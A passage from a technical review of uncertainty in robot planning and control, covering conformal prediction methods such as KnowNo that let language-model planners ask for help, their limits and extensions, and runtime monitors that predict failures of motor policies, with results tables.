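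The main comparison was with Simple Set, which uses the same letter probabilities but doesn't calibrate them. It adds options from most to least probable until their sum exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 0.85 and the options get 0.70, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. Simple Set needs three options to exceed 0.85, so the robot asks. With a threshold of 0.21, KnowNo would keep only the first option and act. Simple Set has no coverage guarantee, since the model's probabilities may be wrong.

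In the simulated tabletop task, the robot had to carry out a single instruction involving three blocks and three bowls in different colours. The instructions were vague about the object, the number or the position, and Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials of each method on each type of ambiguity. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. At some success levels it asked for help up to 24% less often than Simple Set, with the largest reductions on the more ambiguous instructions.

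Simpler methods were less reliable. One prompted the model to list the options that might be correct, and it succeeded in only 35% of trials with vague positions. Another had the model label its own plan "certain" or "uncertain". It did well at some success levels, but the user couldn't choose the level. A third method prompted the model 20 times, with different examples each time, and counted the answers. It often did well while rarely asking for help, but it took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option in 20 attempts, so beyond a certain point, asking for help more often didn't raise the success rate.

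In the next experiment, a UR5, a real robot arm, sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes. Each trial used three of 28 items, and the prompt included the person's opinion of only ten foods. In the third experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had to carry out a single request, such as fetching a drink, putting something in a drawer or throwing it in the right bin. The target was 75% for sorting and 85% in the kitchen. In the table, "correct plan" means the planner chose the right steps, and "task done" means the robot also carried them out.

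| Task and method | Correct plan | Task done | Average set size | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% | 0% |
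| Kitchen, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 (planner only) | 87% | – | 2.50 | 86% | 86% |

To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues first tuned Simple Set in simulation until its plans succeeded as often as KnowNo's. In both experiments, the share of steps in which KnowNo asked for help was then 14 percentage points lower than Simple Set's. Without the tuning, Simple Set asked for help in 87% of sorting steps.

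Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, from 38% to 74%. But the robot completed only 4 of its 50 trials without asking, so someone had to be available almost all the time. Some of the questions were unavoidable because the prompt left out most of the person's preferences. In a smaller experiment with two robot arms, where every instruction was ambiguous by design, the robot asked in 92% of cases. The 74% success rate is also so close to the 75% target partly by luck, since a rate near 75% measured over 50 trials has a standard error of about six percentage points.

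In the kitchen, the planner succeeded 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but the robot finished only 76% of the tasks. The motions succeeded about 86% of the time, which accounts for the difference (0.87 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75). KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of step, and it assumes that the list of objects in the prompt is accurate and that the person answers correctly. For some of the harder jobs, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the robot followed a scripted motion with the objects' positions already known, rather than a learned policy.

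The last row of the table is a good test of the claim that coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was noticeably biased towards options D and E and against A and B. Calibrated on its own scores, it still kept the guarantee, with correct plans in 87% of cases, but it did so by asking for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for PaLM 2-L.

Ren and colleagues also tried a version of PaLM 2-L with extra training in following instructions. It reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the robot asked for help just as often. The robot asks for help with two options as well as with four, so smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions. If the model's probabilities are accurate, KnowNo gives the smallest average set that reaches the target. Minimising the number of questions is a different problem, which Ren and colleagues left for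 later work.

A set with one option also doesn't prove that the instruction was clear. In one kitchen scenario with a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers, the user asked the robot to put "the soda" in "the drawer". KnowNo's set contained only putting the Coke in the top drawer. The user happened to mean that, so the trial counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the other drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

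## Limits of the planner's guarantee and later extensions

The guarantee that Ren and colleagues prove for KnowNo holds only if the scenes are familiar, the list of objects is correct, the robot's motions succeed and the person answers correctly. KnowNo also needs access to its model's token probabilities.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose an engineer sets the planner's threshold using 400 requests from ten homes, then installs the robot in an eleventh. Requests from the same home resemble each other because each family has its own habits, such as saying "the usual mug" or always naming the shelf. The threshold therefore reflects ten households more than 400 separate cases. If the eleventh family talks differently, exchangeability fails and the proof no longer guarantees any level of coverage.

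In the few tests on unfamiliar scenes, coverage fell only slightly. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with an 85% target on 100 kitchen scenes with new objects and instructions. KnowNo succeeded in 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4 Turbo. The standard error is almost four percentage points, so the shortfall with GPT-3.5 could be due to chance.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, calibrated a small language model in a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes, then tested it in a smaller grid of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The target was 95%, and two versions of the model reached 95.1% and 98.1% over 80 scenarios. However, both had reached 98.7% on familiar scenes, so they started 3.7 points above the target.

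An engineer can correct for some changes by weighting the calibration examples. If requests involving the stove make up 5% of the calibration set but 15% of requests in the new home, each stove example in the calibration set should count three times as much. This works only if requests still mean the same thing. If "the usual mug" now refers to a different mug, the engineer needs new examples from that home.

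Perception errors can break the guarantee even in a familiar kitchen. If the camera misses the plastic bowl, the planner's list contains only the metal one, and the robot may put it in the microwave without asking. One remedy is to calibrate with the lists that the robot's own camera produces, including any errors. When the right object is missing from a list, the correct answer becomes "an option not listed here". Calibration adjusts the threshold to account for how rarely the model picks that answer, so the robot will ask more questions.

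Language models also invent objects. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply the model's probability for each option by a feasibility score:

p(y) = p\*(y) × a(y)

Here p\*(y) is the probability of the option's letter, as in KnowNo, and a(y) is the option's feasibility. In the simplest version, a(y) is 1 if every object in the option is on the robot's list and 0 otherwise. Another version uses the probability that the language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe". Suppose the plastic and metal bowls have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.41 and feasibility scores of 0.95 and 0.10. The products are about 0.42 and 0.04, so only the plastic bowl passes a threshold of 0.21, and the robot would use it without asking.

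In the simulated tabletop task, with GPT-4 and a 60% success rate, the list check cut the share of trials with a question from 30.1% to 8.9%. In the kitchen task, Mullen and Manocha combined both checks and cut that share from 63% to 42% at a 70% success rate. They tried a range of thresholds instead of calibrating one, so these results come with no guarantee, although conformal prediction could calibrate the new scores too. Their kitchen robot had no arm, so a person put the selected object in its basket.

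If the object list misses an object, the list check can't recover it and gives a score of zero to any option that mentions it. Mullen and Manocha also tested a third score, based on how confidently a vision model detects each object in the camera image. In 4 of the 20 scenes where a vision-language model wrote the object list, the list included objects that weren't there, and this third score helped screen them out.

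No planning threshold can prevent failures that occur because the motor policy can't execute the chosen step. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen, about 14% of the motions failed. If the planner fails in at most 15% of tasks and the arm in 14%, up to 29% of tasks can fail, whether or not the two kinds of failure are related. To guarantee 80% success overall, the engineer would have to limit planning errors to 6%, so the robot would ask more questions. UPS instead checks, before the robot moves, whether any of the policy's motions is likely to produce the requested result.

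Wrong answers from the user add to the failures. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option in 5% of those, another 3.4% of tasks can fail, and an 85% guarantee drops to about 82%. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration but did not test this.

When a language model returns only text, the robot can prompt it repeatedly and use each option's share of the votes as its score, so 13 votes out of 20 for the plastic bowl become 0.65. Conformal prediction works with these scores, but if the correct option gets no votes in more than about 15% of calibration tasks, a robot with an 85% target must keep every option and always ask for help. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) adapted a method called LofreeCP to robot instructions. LofreeCP combines the vote counts with how similar the answers are in meaning and how widely they vary.

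### What average coverage can hide

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is only an average. Suppose a robot's set contains the correct option for 88% of 950 routine requests and 40% of 50 dangerous ones:

(950 × 0.88 + 50 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 0.856

The robot meets its 85% target but misses the correct option in 30 of the 50 dangerous cases.

Calibrating dangerous requests separately works only if the robot can recognise them in advance, for instance because they involve a stove, oven or microwave. For a 95% target, 19 dangerous examples are enough, but with so few there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that coverage will be below 90%.

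Coverage also doesn't limit which other options the set can contain. On test cases where safety was critical, Liang and colleagues found that KnowNo succeeded 83% of the time, close to its 85% target. Yet 64% of its sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 7% on a more ordinary mix of requests. When a set contains several options, the robot asks a person to choose, so it doesn't necessarily carry out an unsafe one. On the ordinary mix, it chose an unsafe action without asking in only 1% of cases. But the person may have to notice that one of the choices is dangerous.

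Even with 85% coverage, a robot can be wrong more than 15% of the time when it acts alone. On the ordinary mix, KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo asked for help in 77.5% of cases and was wrong in 35.3% of the cases where it did not ask. Its overall success rate of 84.5% came largely from people choosing the right option. For a user who leaves the room, the error rate without help matters more than the overall success rate.

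Another approach is to limit the expected harm. Suppose using the wrong drawer counts as 1 unit of harm and putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts as 100. A robot that makes these mistakes in 14% and 1% of tasks, respectively, has an expected harm of 1.14 units per task. If the rates are 10% and 5%, the expected harm is 5.1 units, although coverage is 85% in both cases.

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) develops a guarantee on this kind of risk for robots that work alongside people. The robot assigns a confidence score to each thing the person might intend, and its planner turns these predictions into a set of possible actions. The robot asks for help only if the set has more than one action. For example, if a person might be going to the sink or the fridge, and the robot should move left in both cases, it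 doesn't need to ask which. The method aims to keep the burden of questions as low as possible while staying within the risk limit.

### Introspective Planning

Liang and colleagues argue that an overall help rate is a poor measure, because a good robot should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. They measure the overask rate, which is the share of clear instructions on which the robot is uncertain, and the overstep rate, which is the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong.

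Introspective Planning gives the language model worked examples of how to reason about a request. To prepare them, a person marks the valid options for each task in a training set. The model then explains why those options are valid, and the software stores the explanation with the task. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored tasks with the most similar wording and adds them to the prompt. The model reasons about the new task and either lists the valid options directly or gives probabilities for conformal prediction. For conformal prediction, the calibration tasks must not be among the stored ones, or their answers would appear in the prompt during calibration.

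The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household requests, including some where safety mattered. Only the two conformal methods had a target, which was 85%.

| Method | Success | Trials with help | Overask | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Model lists the valid options | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 87.5% | 67.0% | 10.3% | 30.8% |
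| Introspective Planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective Planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

With conformal prediction, the stored explanations nearly eliminated unnecessary questions while keeping success above the 85% target. The direct version, which has no guarantee, did even better, partly because the conformal threshold is set to meet that target rather than to maximize success. Even so, the direct version asked for help only slightly more often than the conformal one and was wrong far less often when it acted alone.

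These results depend on how many labelled examples are available. About 100 stored tasks were enough for satisfactory performance, and going beyond 200 helped little. The direct version's success rate was 92% on the 100 unfamiliar scenes, compared with 99.5% on the corresponding familiar ones. Liang and colleagues also note that their conformal version treats the options as mutually exclusive, although several may be valid. When they calibrated for the complete set of valid options, the robot became too cautious.

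### Training for fewer questions, longer tasks and teams

CoFineLLM reduces questions by changing the model itself. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct action, and Wang and colleagues add a penalty for sets with more than one option. Let δ be the current threshold, p_y the probability of the correct action and p_max that of its strongest rival. The penalty is approximately

max(p_max − δ, 0) if p_y ≥ δ, and 0 otherwise

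With a threshold of δ = 0.21, a correct action at 0.60 and a rival at 0.30, the penalty is 0.09. It disappears once the rival drops to 0.21. If the correct action is below the threshold, only ordinary training applies, so the model learns which action is correct before it learns to be decisive. The threshold changes as the model learns, so the software recalculates it at regular intervals.

In the grid world, with a 95% target, the penalty cut the share of steps with a question from 12.7% to 9.7% and raised the share of missions without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%. Ordinary training had already accounted for most of the reduction in questions, since the untrained model needed help at every step. The finished model still needs calibration before use, because the guarantee comes from calibration and not from the penalty.

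Some instructions also specify an order, such as "take the cup to the sink, but only after you have closed the fridge". Temporal logic expresses rules like "eventually", "always" and "not until" as formulas that software can check. *HERACLEs*, the planner in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), uses such a formula to order subtasks, while a language model chooses the actions for each. With GPT-3.5, its accuracy was 96% on the easiest group of tasks and 93% on the hardest. SayCan, an earlier language-model planner, also reached 96% on the easiest group but only 14% on the hardest. These figures measure the accuracy of the plans, not how often the robot has to ask for help. Translating the user's words into a formula can introduce errors, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies a form of conformal prediction to that translation.

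The number of options grows quickly with the number of robots. If each of five robots can take ten actions, a central planner has 100,000 combinations to compare. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, have the robots choose in turn, so the planner handles five questions with ten options each. Each robot sees the earlier choices and has its own prediction set, so the user can tell which robot needs help. If a set contains several actions, the team can try a different order of robots before asking a person.

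The guarantee covers the plan for the whole team. In tests, this approach needed less computation and less help than central planning, and its advantage grew with team size. It assumes that the robots carry out every action without error, that they know where all objects are, and that the objects don't move.

### Do newer models ask at the right time?

Better models ask fewer unnecessary questions even without calibration, but the available tests don't show that they ask at the right times. When Liang and colleagues had the model list the valid options, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo cut the overask rate from 20.5% to 3.8%. The overstep rate, the share of confident decisions that were wrong, fell from 57.3% but was still 36.2%.

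AmbiK, a benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues, tests this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. In one pair, both instructions tell the robot to make coffee, but one says to pour it into "a ceramic mug" and the other just "a mug". A ceramic and a glass mug are available, so the robot should ask which to use when told only "a mug", because the choice depends on the user's preference. It shouldn't ask whether to wash vegetables for a salad, since common sense settles that. The benchmark has a separate category for ambiguities that affect safety.

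Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, using 100 tasks for calibration and 800 for testing. The robot usually asked for help either almost every time or almost never. KnowNo's prediction set was larger for the ambiguous version of an instruction than for the unambiguous one in only 16% of pairs with GPT-4 and 40% with Llama-3-8B. These figures come from their results table, but their text gives a figure below 10%. In most cases, asking the model to label its plan "certain" or "uncertain" identified the user's intention more accurately than the three conformal methods did.

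This doesn't disprove the conformal guarantee. Ivanova and colleagues measure success differently from Ren and colleagues, by checking whether the options contain keywords from the intended action. When Ivanova's team ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 79% of cases and asked for help in 80%, which they consider consistent with the original results. Their own tasks are longer and involve more objects, and they suspect that KnowNo's earlier success was due in large part to simple, uniform instructions.

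All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and none of the tests covers a current reasoning model. In 2026, Pathak and Krishna tested small open vision-language models, and three of them asked for help every time, which suggests that the problem persists. It is still unknown whether the largest current models ask at the right time.

### Is the guarantee worth having?

The main argument for calibration is that it doesn't depend on the answer to that question. An engineer can replace the language model, repeat the calibration and keep the same target, even if the new model is badly overconfident. A prompt that works well with one model may not work as well with another.

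The argument against the guarantee is that its exact percentage will rarely apply to a robot in use, because homes change, cameras miss objects and people give wrong answers. Introspective Planning also shows that good examples can improve the robot's decisions more than a calibrated threshold does.

Which of the two arguments matters more depends on whether the engineer can collect representative requests. A robot that handles the same kinds of orders every day in one warehouse can come close to meeting the conditions, but a new home robot can't because it has no record of how its owners talk. A family making 20 requests a day would need 20 days to supply 400 examples, and until then the robot could ask them to confirm every request.

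## Signals that a running motor policy is about to fail

A motion can fail even when the planner is well calibrated, so a runtime monitor checks for failures while the arm is moving. Each time the policy produces an action chunk, the monitor computes a score from the camera images, the proposed actions or the policy network's activations. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which engineers usually set from successful runs.

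Researchers compare monitors with two measures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run gets 50%, the same as guessing. ROC-AUC is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing again gives 50%.

### Why the spread of actions misleads

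The simplest score comes from drawing several chunks for the same image and measuring how much they differ. With a diffusion or flow policy, this only takes fresh random noise. But the variance of an action mixes two kinds of uncertainty, as Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out. If a is the action, x what the robot senses and θ the policy's learned weights, then

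Var(a | x) = E_θ[Var(a | x, θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | x, θ)]

The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is the average spread of actions within a single trained policy. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is how much the average action differs between policies that would all fit the training data.

A robot can grasp a bowl on the left of its rim, coded as −1, or on the right, coded as +1. If two copies of a policy each choose either side half the time, the variance within each copy is 1 and the variance between their means is 0. Nothing is wrong, because both grasps work. If one copy always goes left and the other always goes right, the variance within each copy is 0 and the variance between their means is 1. The total variance is the same, but the copies now differ because the training data did not settle what to do. If both copies always reach for the same spot where there is no rim, both variances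 are 0 even though the robot fails.

A robot normally runs one copy of its policy, so repeated sampling measures only the first term. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that repeated sampling worked poorly in PushT, a simulated task with a T-shaped block, because successful runs could also have high variance. In another simulation, where two mobile robots close a box, it detected only 26% of failures. Training the policy to estimate its own error doesn't solve the problem either. *LM-X* (2026) describes a flow policy trained this way, but acknowledges that its estimate doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

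The spread of a policy's sampled actions still gives some information about whether it will fail. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested π0, a flow-based VLA, on simulated household tasks. On tasks the paper's own failure monitor had not been trained on, the variance of ten sampled actions predicted failure with an ROC-AUC of 75%, slightly above the monitor's 73%.

### Consistency between overlapping chunks

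Agia and colleagues compare what the policy planned a moment ago with what it plans now. Their score is called STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. The policy predicts h actions, the robot executes the first k, and the policy predicts again, so two successive chunks both cover the same h − k future actions. The computer draws a batch of chunks each time and measures the statistical distance D̂ between the two batches over the shared actions. After j such comparisons, at time t = jk, the score is

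η_t = Σ D̂(π̄_ik, π̃_(i+1)k), summed from i = 0 to j − 1

where π̄ is the earlier distribution of the shared actions and π̃ the later one. Because the distances add up, a slight but persistent jitter eventually raises an alarm.

Suppose a robot can pass a cup on the left or the right, with h = 4 and k = 2. The chunks at time 0 cover actions 0 to 3, those at time 2 cover actions 2 to 5, and those at time 4 cover actions 4 to 7. At time 0, nine of ten sampled chunks pass on the left, and at time 2, nine of ten do so again. One distance that Agia and colleagues tried is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the earlier and later shares for each side. Here the shares match, so the distance is 0. At time 4, only one chunk in ten passes on the left, and the distance for actions 4 and 5 is

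0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

The score jumps from 0 to 1.76 as the arm changes its mind in front of the cup. The variance stays the same throughout. With left as 0 and right as 1, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at all three times. (The real method compares whole motions instead of two labels.)

STAC needs no failed runs to set its threshold. Agia and colleagues used 50 successful runs per simulated task and tested the method on diffusion policies. In PushT, it was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. In the box task, which included boxes of unfamiliar sizes, one version of STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs.

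However, STAC misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. In tests where most failures involved stalling, drifting away or steadily doing the wrong thing, it detected only 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore run a vision-language model alongside it in a system called Sentinel. The model receives the task description, a video of the run so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. It needs the video because, when given a single image instead, it classified every successful run of the box task as a failure.

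Sentinel detected 93% of these slow failures, though the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. In 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model detected 9, and the combination detected all 10 with one false alarm. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to knock something over. Current models may well do better.

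STAC adds computation because it samples the policy repeatedly at each step. According to Gu and colleagues, Agia and colleagues' diffusion policies were small enough for 256 samples per step. Gu and colleagues used large VLAs and could draw only ten, which still slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST, a variant that outputs tokens, by 2.2. With ten samples, STAC reached an ROC-AUC of 83 to 85% on π0-FAST but only 47 to 48% on π0, which is no better than guessing. The small number of samples can't fully explain the poor result on π0, because comparing one chunk with the next gave 68 to 69% on the same model.

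### Disagreement between copies of a policy

An engineer can measure epistemic uncertainty directly with an ensemble, by training several copies of the policy and scoring how much their predictions differ. The copies should agree where the demonstrations make clear what to do and differ elsewhere. This takes a lot of compute for large VLAs, and *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes it as often impractical.

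Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, reduce the cost by starting from one pretrained policy and training it further twice, on the same data in a different random order. They then compare the velocity fields v₁ and v₂ that the two copies follow from noise to motion. Let s run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished motion), and let x_s be the half-finished motion at s. The score is the average over ten steps of

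s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁(x_s) − v₂(x_s)‖²

The weight s/(1 − s) grows with s, so late differences count most. Römer and colleagues derive it from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the copies' action distributions. Because the score compares whole distributions, two copies that both allow a left and a right route can get a low score even if their sampled actions vary widely.

Across PushT, a simulated household benchmark and three real tasks, this score averaged 72% balanced accuracy, eight points above the best alternative. On the real tasks, two copies reached 73% and added 89 milliseconds to each policy call, which then took about 1.5 times as long. Four copies reached 78%, but each call took 2.5 times as long. Römer and colleagues note that a scene that looks simple to the policy can still be difficult, for instance because objects make complex contact.

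Lee and Har avoid the second round of training. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection, creates four variants of a single policy by adding small random changes to some of its weights, and keeps these changes fixed for a whole run. The original policy controls the robot. All five policies get the same starting noise, and the score is the variance of the actions they predict.

π0.5, a successor to π0, was tested in 6,000 simulated runs with altered object positions, surroundings or objects. The variance across perturbed variants had an average ROC-AUC of 86.6%, compared with 81.4% for the variance across five ordinary samples, and it did better in all 12 groups of tasks. Both methods used the same number of predictions and the same variance formula, so this is a fair test of measuring epistemic instead of aleatoric uncertainty.

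Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, but it still needs tuning. On a real arm, changes of strength 0.1 gave an ROC-AUC of 75%, while a strength of 0.3 gave 40%, worse than guessing. They chose the strength using 20 successful and 10 failed runs. The variants also inherit whatever the original policy learned, so they may all make the same mistake. When Römer and colleagues tested perturbed weights on their real tasks, balanced accuracy was 68%, about five points lower than with a second trained copy, and the method added 29 milliseconds.

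### Novelty learned from successful runs

Novelty scores measure how much the current situation differs from those in successful runs. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) compared several of these scores. According to Gu and colleagues, the two best were random network distillation (RND) and logpZO.

RND works on an embedding e, a list of numbers with which a network represents the current situation. One small network, f_target, has random weights that never change. The engineer trains another, f_pred, to reproduce its output on embeddings from successful runs. The score is the remaining error:

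u_t = ‖f_pred(e_t) − f_target(e_t)‖₂

The error is small for familiar embeddings because f_pred learned the right outputs for them, and it tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. logpZO instead fits a flow model to the successful embeddings and scores how improbable a new one is. Both methods run quickly. In a speed test with π0.5 in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), the first added about 16 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call, and logpZO added about 10.

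A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, so treating unfamiliarity as a sign of failure can cause false alarms. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the boxes, the policy still closed 41% of them, but three scores based on embedding similarity raised an alarm in every successful run. Such scores can also miss failures, since a bowl that is about to slip in a familiar kitchen may look normal until it leaves the gripper.

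How well novelty predicts failure depends on the task. In Lee and Har's simulated tests, the ROC-AUC of RND ranged from 54% to 97%. They also trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. There, RND reached 95% and the perturbed-weights method reached 86%. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot has one narrowly defined task.

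FIPER, a 2025 method from Römer's group, combines RND with a measure of action entropy. The software samples several chunks, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and calculates the share p of predicted positions in each cell. The entropy −Σ p ln p is 0 if all positions fall in one cell and 0.69 if they are split evenly between two. Like variance, entropy also rises when the policy has two good routes, but the novelty score from RND adds separate evidence. Entropy alone did well in Lee and Har's simulations, with an average ROC-AUC of 84%. Entropy and perturbed weights were each the best method in five of the 12 groups.

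FIPER needs only successful runs, but it has to sample the policy repeatedly. Liu and colleagues measured 225 milliseconds per check at 32 chunks per step, including the policy's own computation.

### Denoising loss and token entropy

Diff-DAgger, published by Lee, Kang and Kuo in 2025, uses the diffusion policy's training loss as a score. During training, the network learns to predict the noise added to a demonstrated motion. Diff-DAgger runs the same test on a motion the policy has just produced. A large error suggests that the motion doesn't fit anything the policy learned for this situation. Computing the score requires no further training.

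Agia and colleagues built a similar score for comparison. In the box task, it detected every failure, with false alarms in 9% of successful runs, but it did worse in PushT, where several different motions can work. Repeating the denoising test is also slow. In Liu and colleagues' version for π0.5, a check took 776 milliseconds, more than 11 times as long as running the policy alone.

For policies that output tokens, computing the entropy of each token's probabilities takes very little extra computation, but raw entropy is a weak signal. In Gu and colleagues' tests on two such policies, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, four scores based on token probabilities or entropies averaged between 48% and 62% ROC-AUC.

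Karli and colleagues get more out of it with INSIGHT, which learns how uncertainty develops over a sequence of tokens. For each token, the software records the entropy, the negative log-probability of the chosen token, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty derived from the network's raw outputs. A small classifier with about 300,000 parameters turns these numbers into the probability that the robot needs help at this step. (π0-FAST itself has billions.)

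To train the classifier, a person labelled every step of the recorded runs by whether the action contributed to the task. On 160 real runs of four kitchen tasks, with separate runs for training and testing, the classifier labelled 89% of steps correctly and caught 78% of the steps where the robot needed help. A conformal threshold on entropy alone caught 82% of those steps, but only a third of its alarms were correct, and it labelled 48% of all steps correctly.

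Labelling each run only as a success or a failure is much less work than labelling every step. When INSIGHT's classifier was trained this way, it found just 19% of the steps where a person thought help was needed. In failed runs it first raised an alarm after 7.9 steps on average, compared with 5.6 for the version trained on step labels. But it interrupted successful runs less often, with 0.12 alarms per run compared with 0.71. INSIGHT needs token probabilities, so it can't monitor a flow policy such as π0, which doesn't produce them.

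### Probes on a policy's hidden states

SAFE uses the numbers in the VLA's last hidden layer, before the policy turns them into an action. Gu and colleagues noticed that for π0-FAST, the hidden states of failed runs lie close together even across different tasks. In one example, the hidden state entered the region where failed runs cluster after the robot dropped a pot. A single monitor might therefore work for many tasks, including new ones.

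The monitor is a probe, a very small network g trained on the hidden states e of successful and failed runs. In the simpler of two versions, its score is

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. If the first four steps each contribute 0.1 and the next two 0.9, the score climbs from 0.4 to 2.2. Training pushes s_t towards t in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. The engineer only has to label the outcome of each run, not the moment it went wrong. The second version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps. Either adds less than a millisecond per step.

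Gu and colleagues held out three of ten tasks in the LIBERO simulator and one of four tasks for each robot in the SimplerEnv simulator. Across three VLAs, the simpler probe had an average ROC-AUC of 81% on seen tasks and 78% on unseen ones, where the best alternative reached 74%. The contrast was greatest in SimplerEnv, where the probe fell from 90% on seen tasks to 85% on unseen ones, while one measure of distance between embeddings fell from 88% to 53%.

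These results don't show whether a monitor needs examples of failure, because Gu and colleagues also gave failed runs to the RND and logpZO versions in their comparison. They had to collect many failures, recording 30 failed and 30 successful runs of each of 13 tasks for their real robot arm. The simpler probe was again the best monitor on that arm.

### Predicting the result of an action

In the failed real-robot runs that Gu and colleagues illustrate, SAFE raised its alarm after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. Liu and colleagues try to raise the alarm before the robot moves. Their monitor, ReAP, has two parts, both trained on successful and failed runs. The first detects failure in the current images. It compresses the images into a short list of numbers, z_t, and converts that list into a risk between 0 and 1. The training target is 0 throughout a successful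 run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.

The second part takes z_t and the proposed action chunk and predicts z_(t+H), the list that the detector would produce after H more actions. The detector's final layer converts this prediction into a risk, and ReAP raises an alarm if either this risk or the detector's current risk is too high. For example, suppose the gripper is above a bowl, and the policy could propose closing it on the rim or just beside the rim. The detector gives the same risk in both cases because the image is the same, but the predictor can give a higher risk for closing beside the rim.

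Liu and colleagues checked that the predictor depends on the action. Its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks was 76%, and fell to 67% when they replaced each proposed action with one from another run of the same task. A predictor trained without any action information reached 60%.

So far, however, predicting failures has only a small advantage over recognising visible ones. Balanced accuracy in that test was 74% for the detector alone and 77% for both parts together, and with π0.5 the detector alone was slightly better. The prediction also covers only one action for OpenVLA and ten for the other policies. On the real robot, ReAP recorded alarms without stopping the arm, so it is unknown how many failures an earlier warning would have prevented.

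### Do monitors need examples of failure?

Liu and colleagues ran the main methods on the same recorded runs and trained RND and logpZO only on successful runs. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over five threshold settings. OpenVLA and π0 performed LIBERO's ten long tasks. π0.5 and Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video model, each performed eight tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The time per check, measured with π0.5, includes the 67 milliseconds the policy itself takes.

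| Monitor | Extra training runs | Time (ms) | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | none | 224 | – | 58 | 55 | 51 |
| Diff-DAgger | none | 776 | – | 53 | 56 | 46 |
| RND | successes | 83 | 72 | 87 | 73 | 59 |
| logpZO | successes | 77 | 53 | 86 | 78 | 56 |
| FIPER | successes | 225 | 81 | 87 | 82 | 60 |
| SAFE, simple probe | both | 67 | 69 | 87 | 67 | 56 |
| SAFE, LSTM | both | – | 53 | 87 | 60 | 64 |
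| ReAP | both | 81 | 77 | 87 | 79 | 78 |

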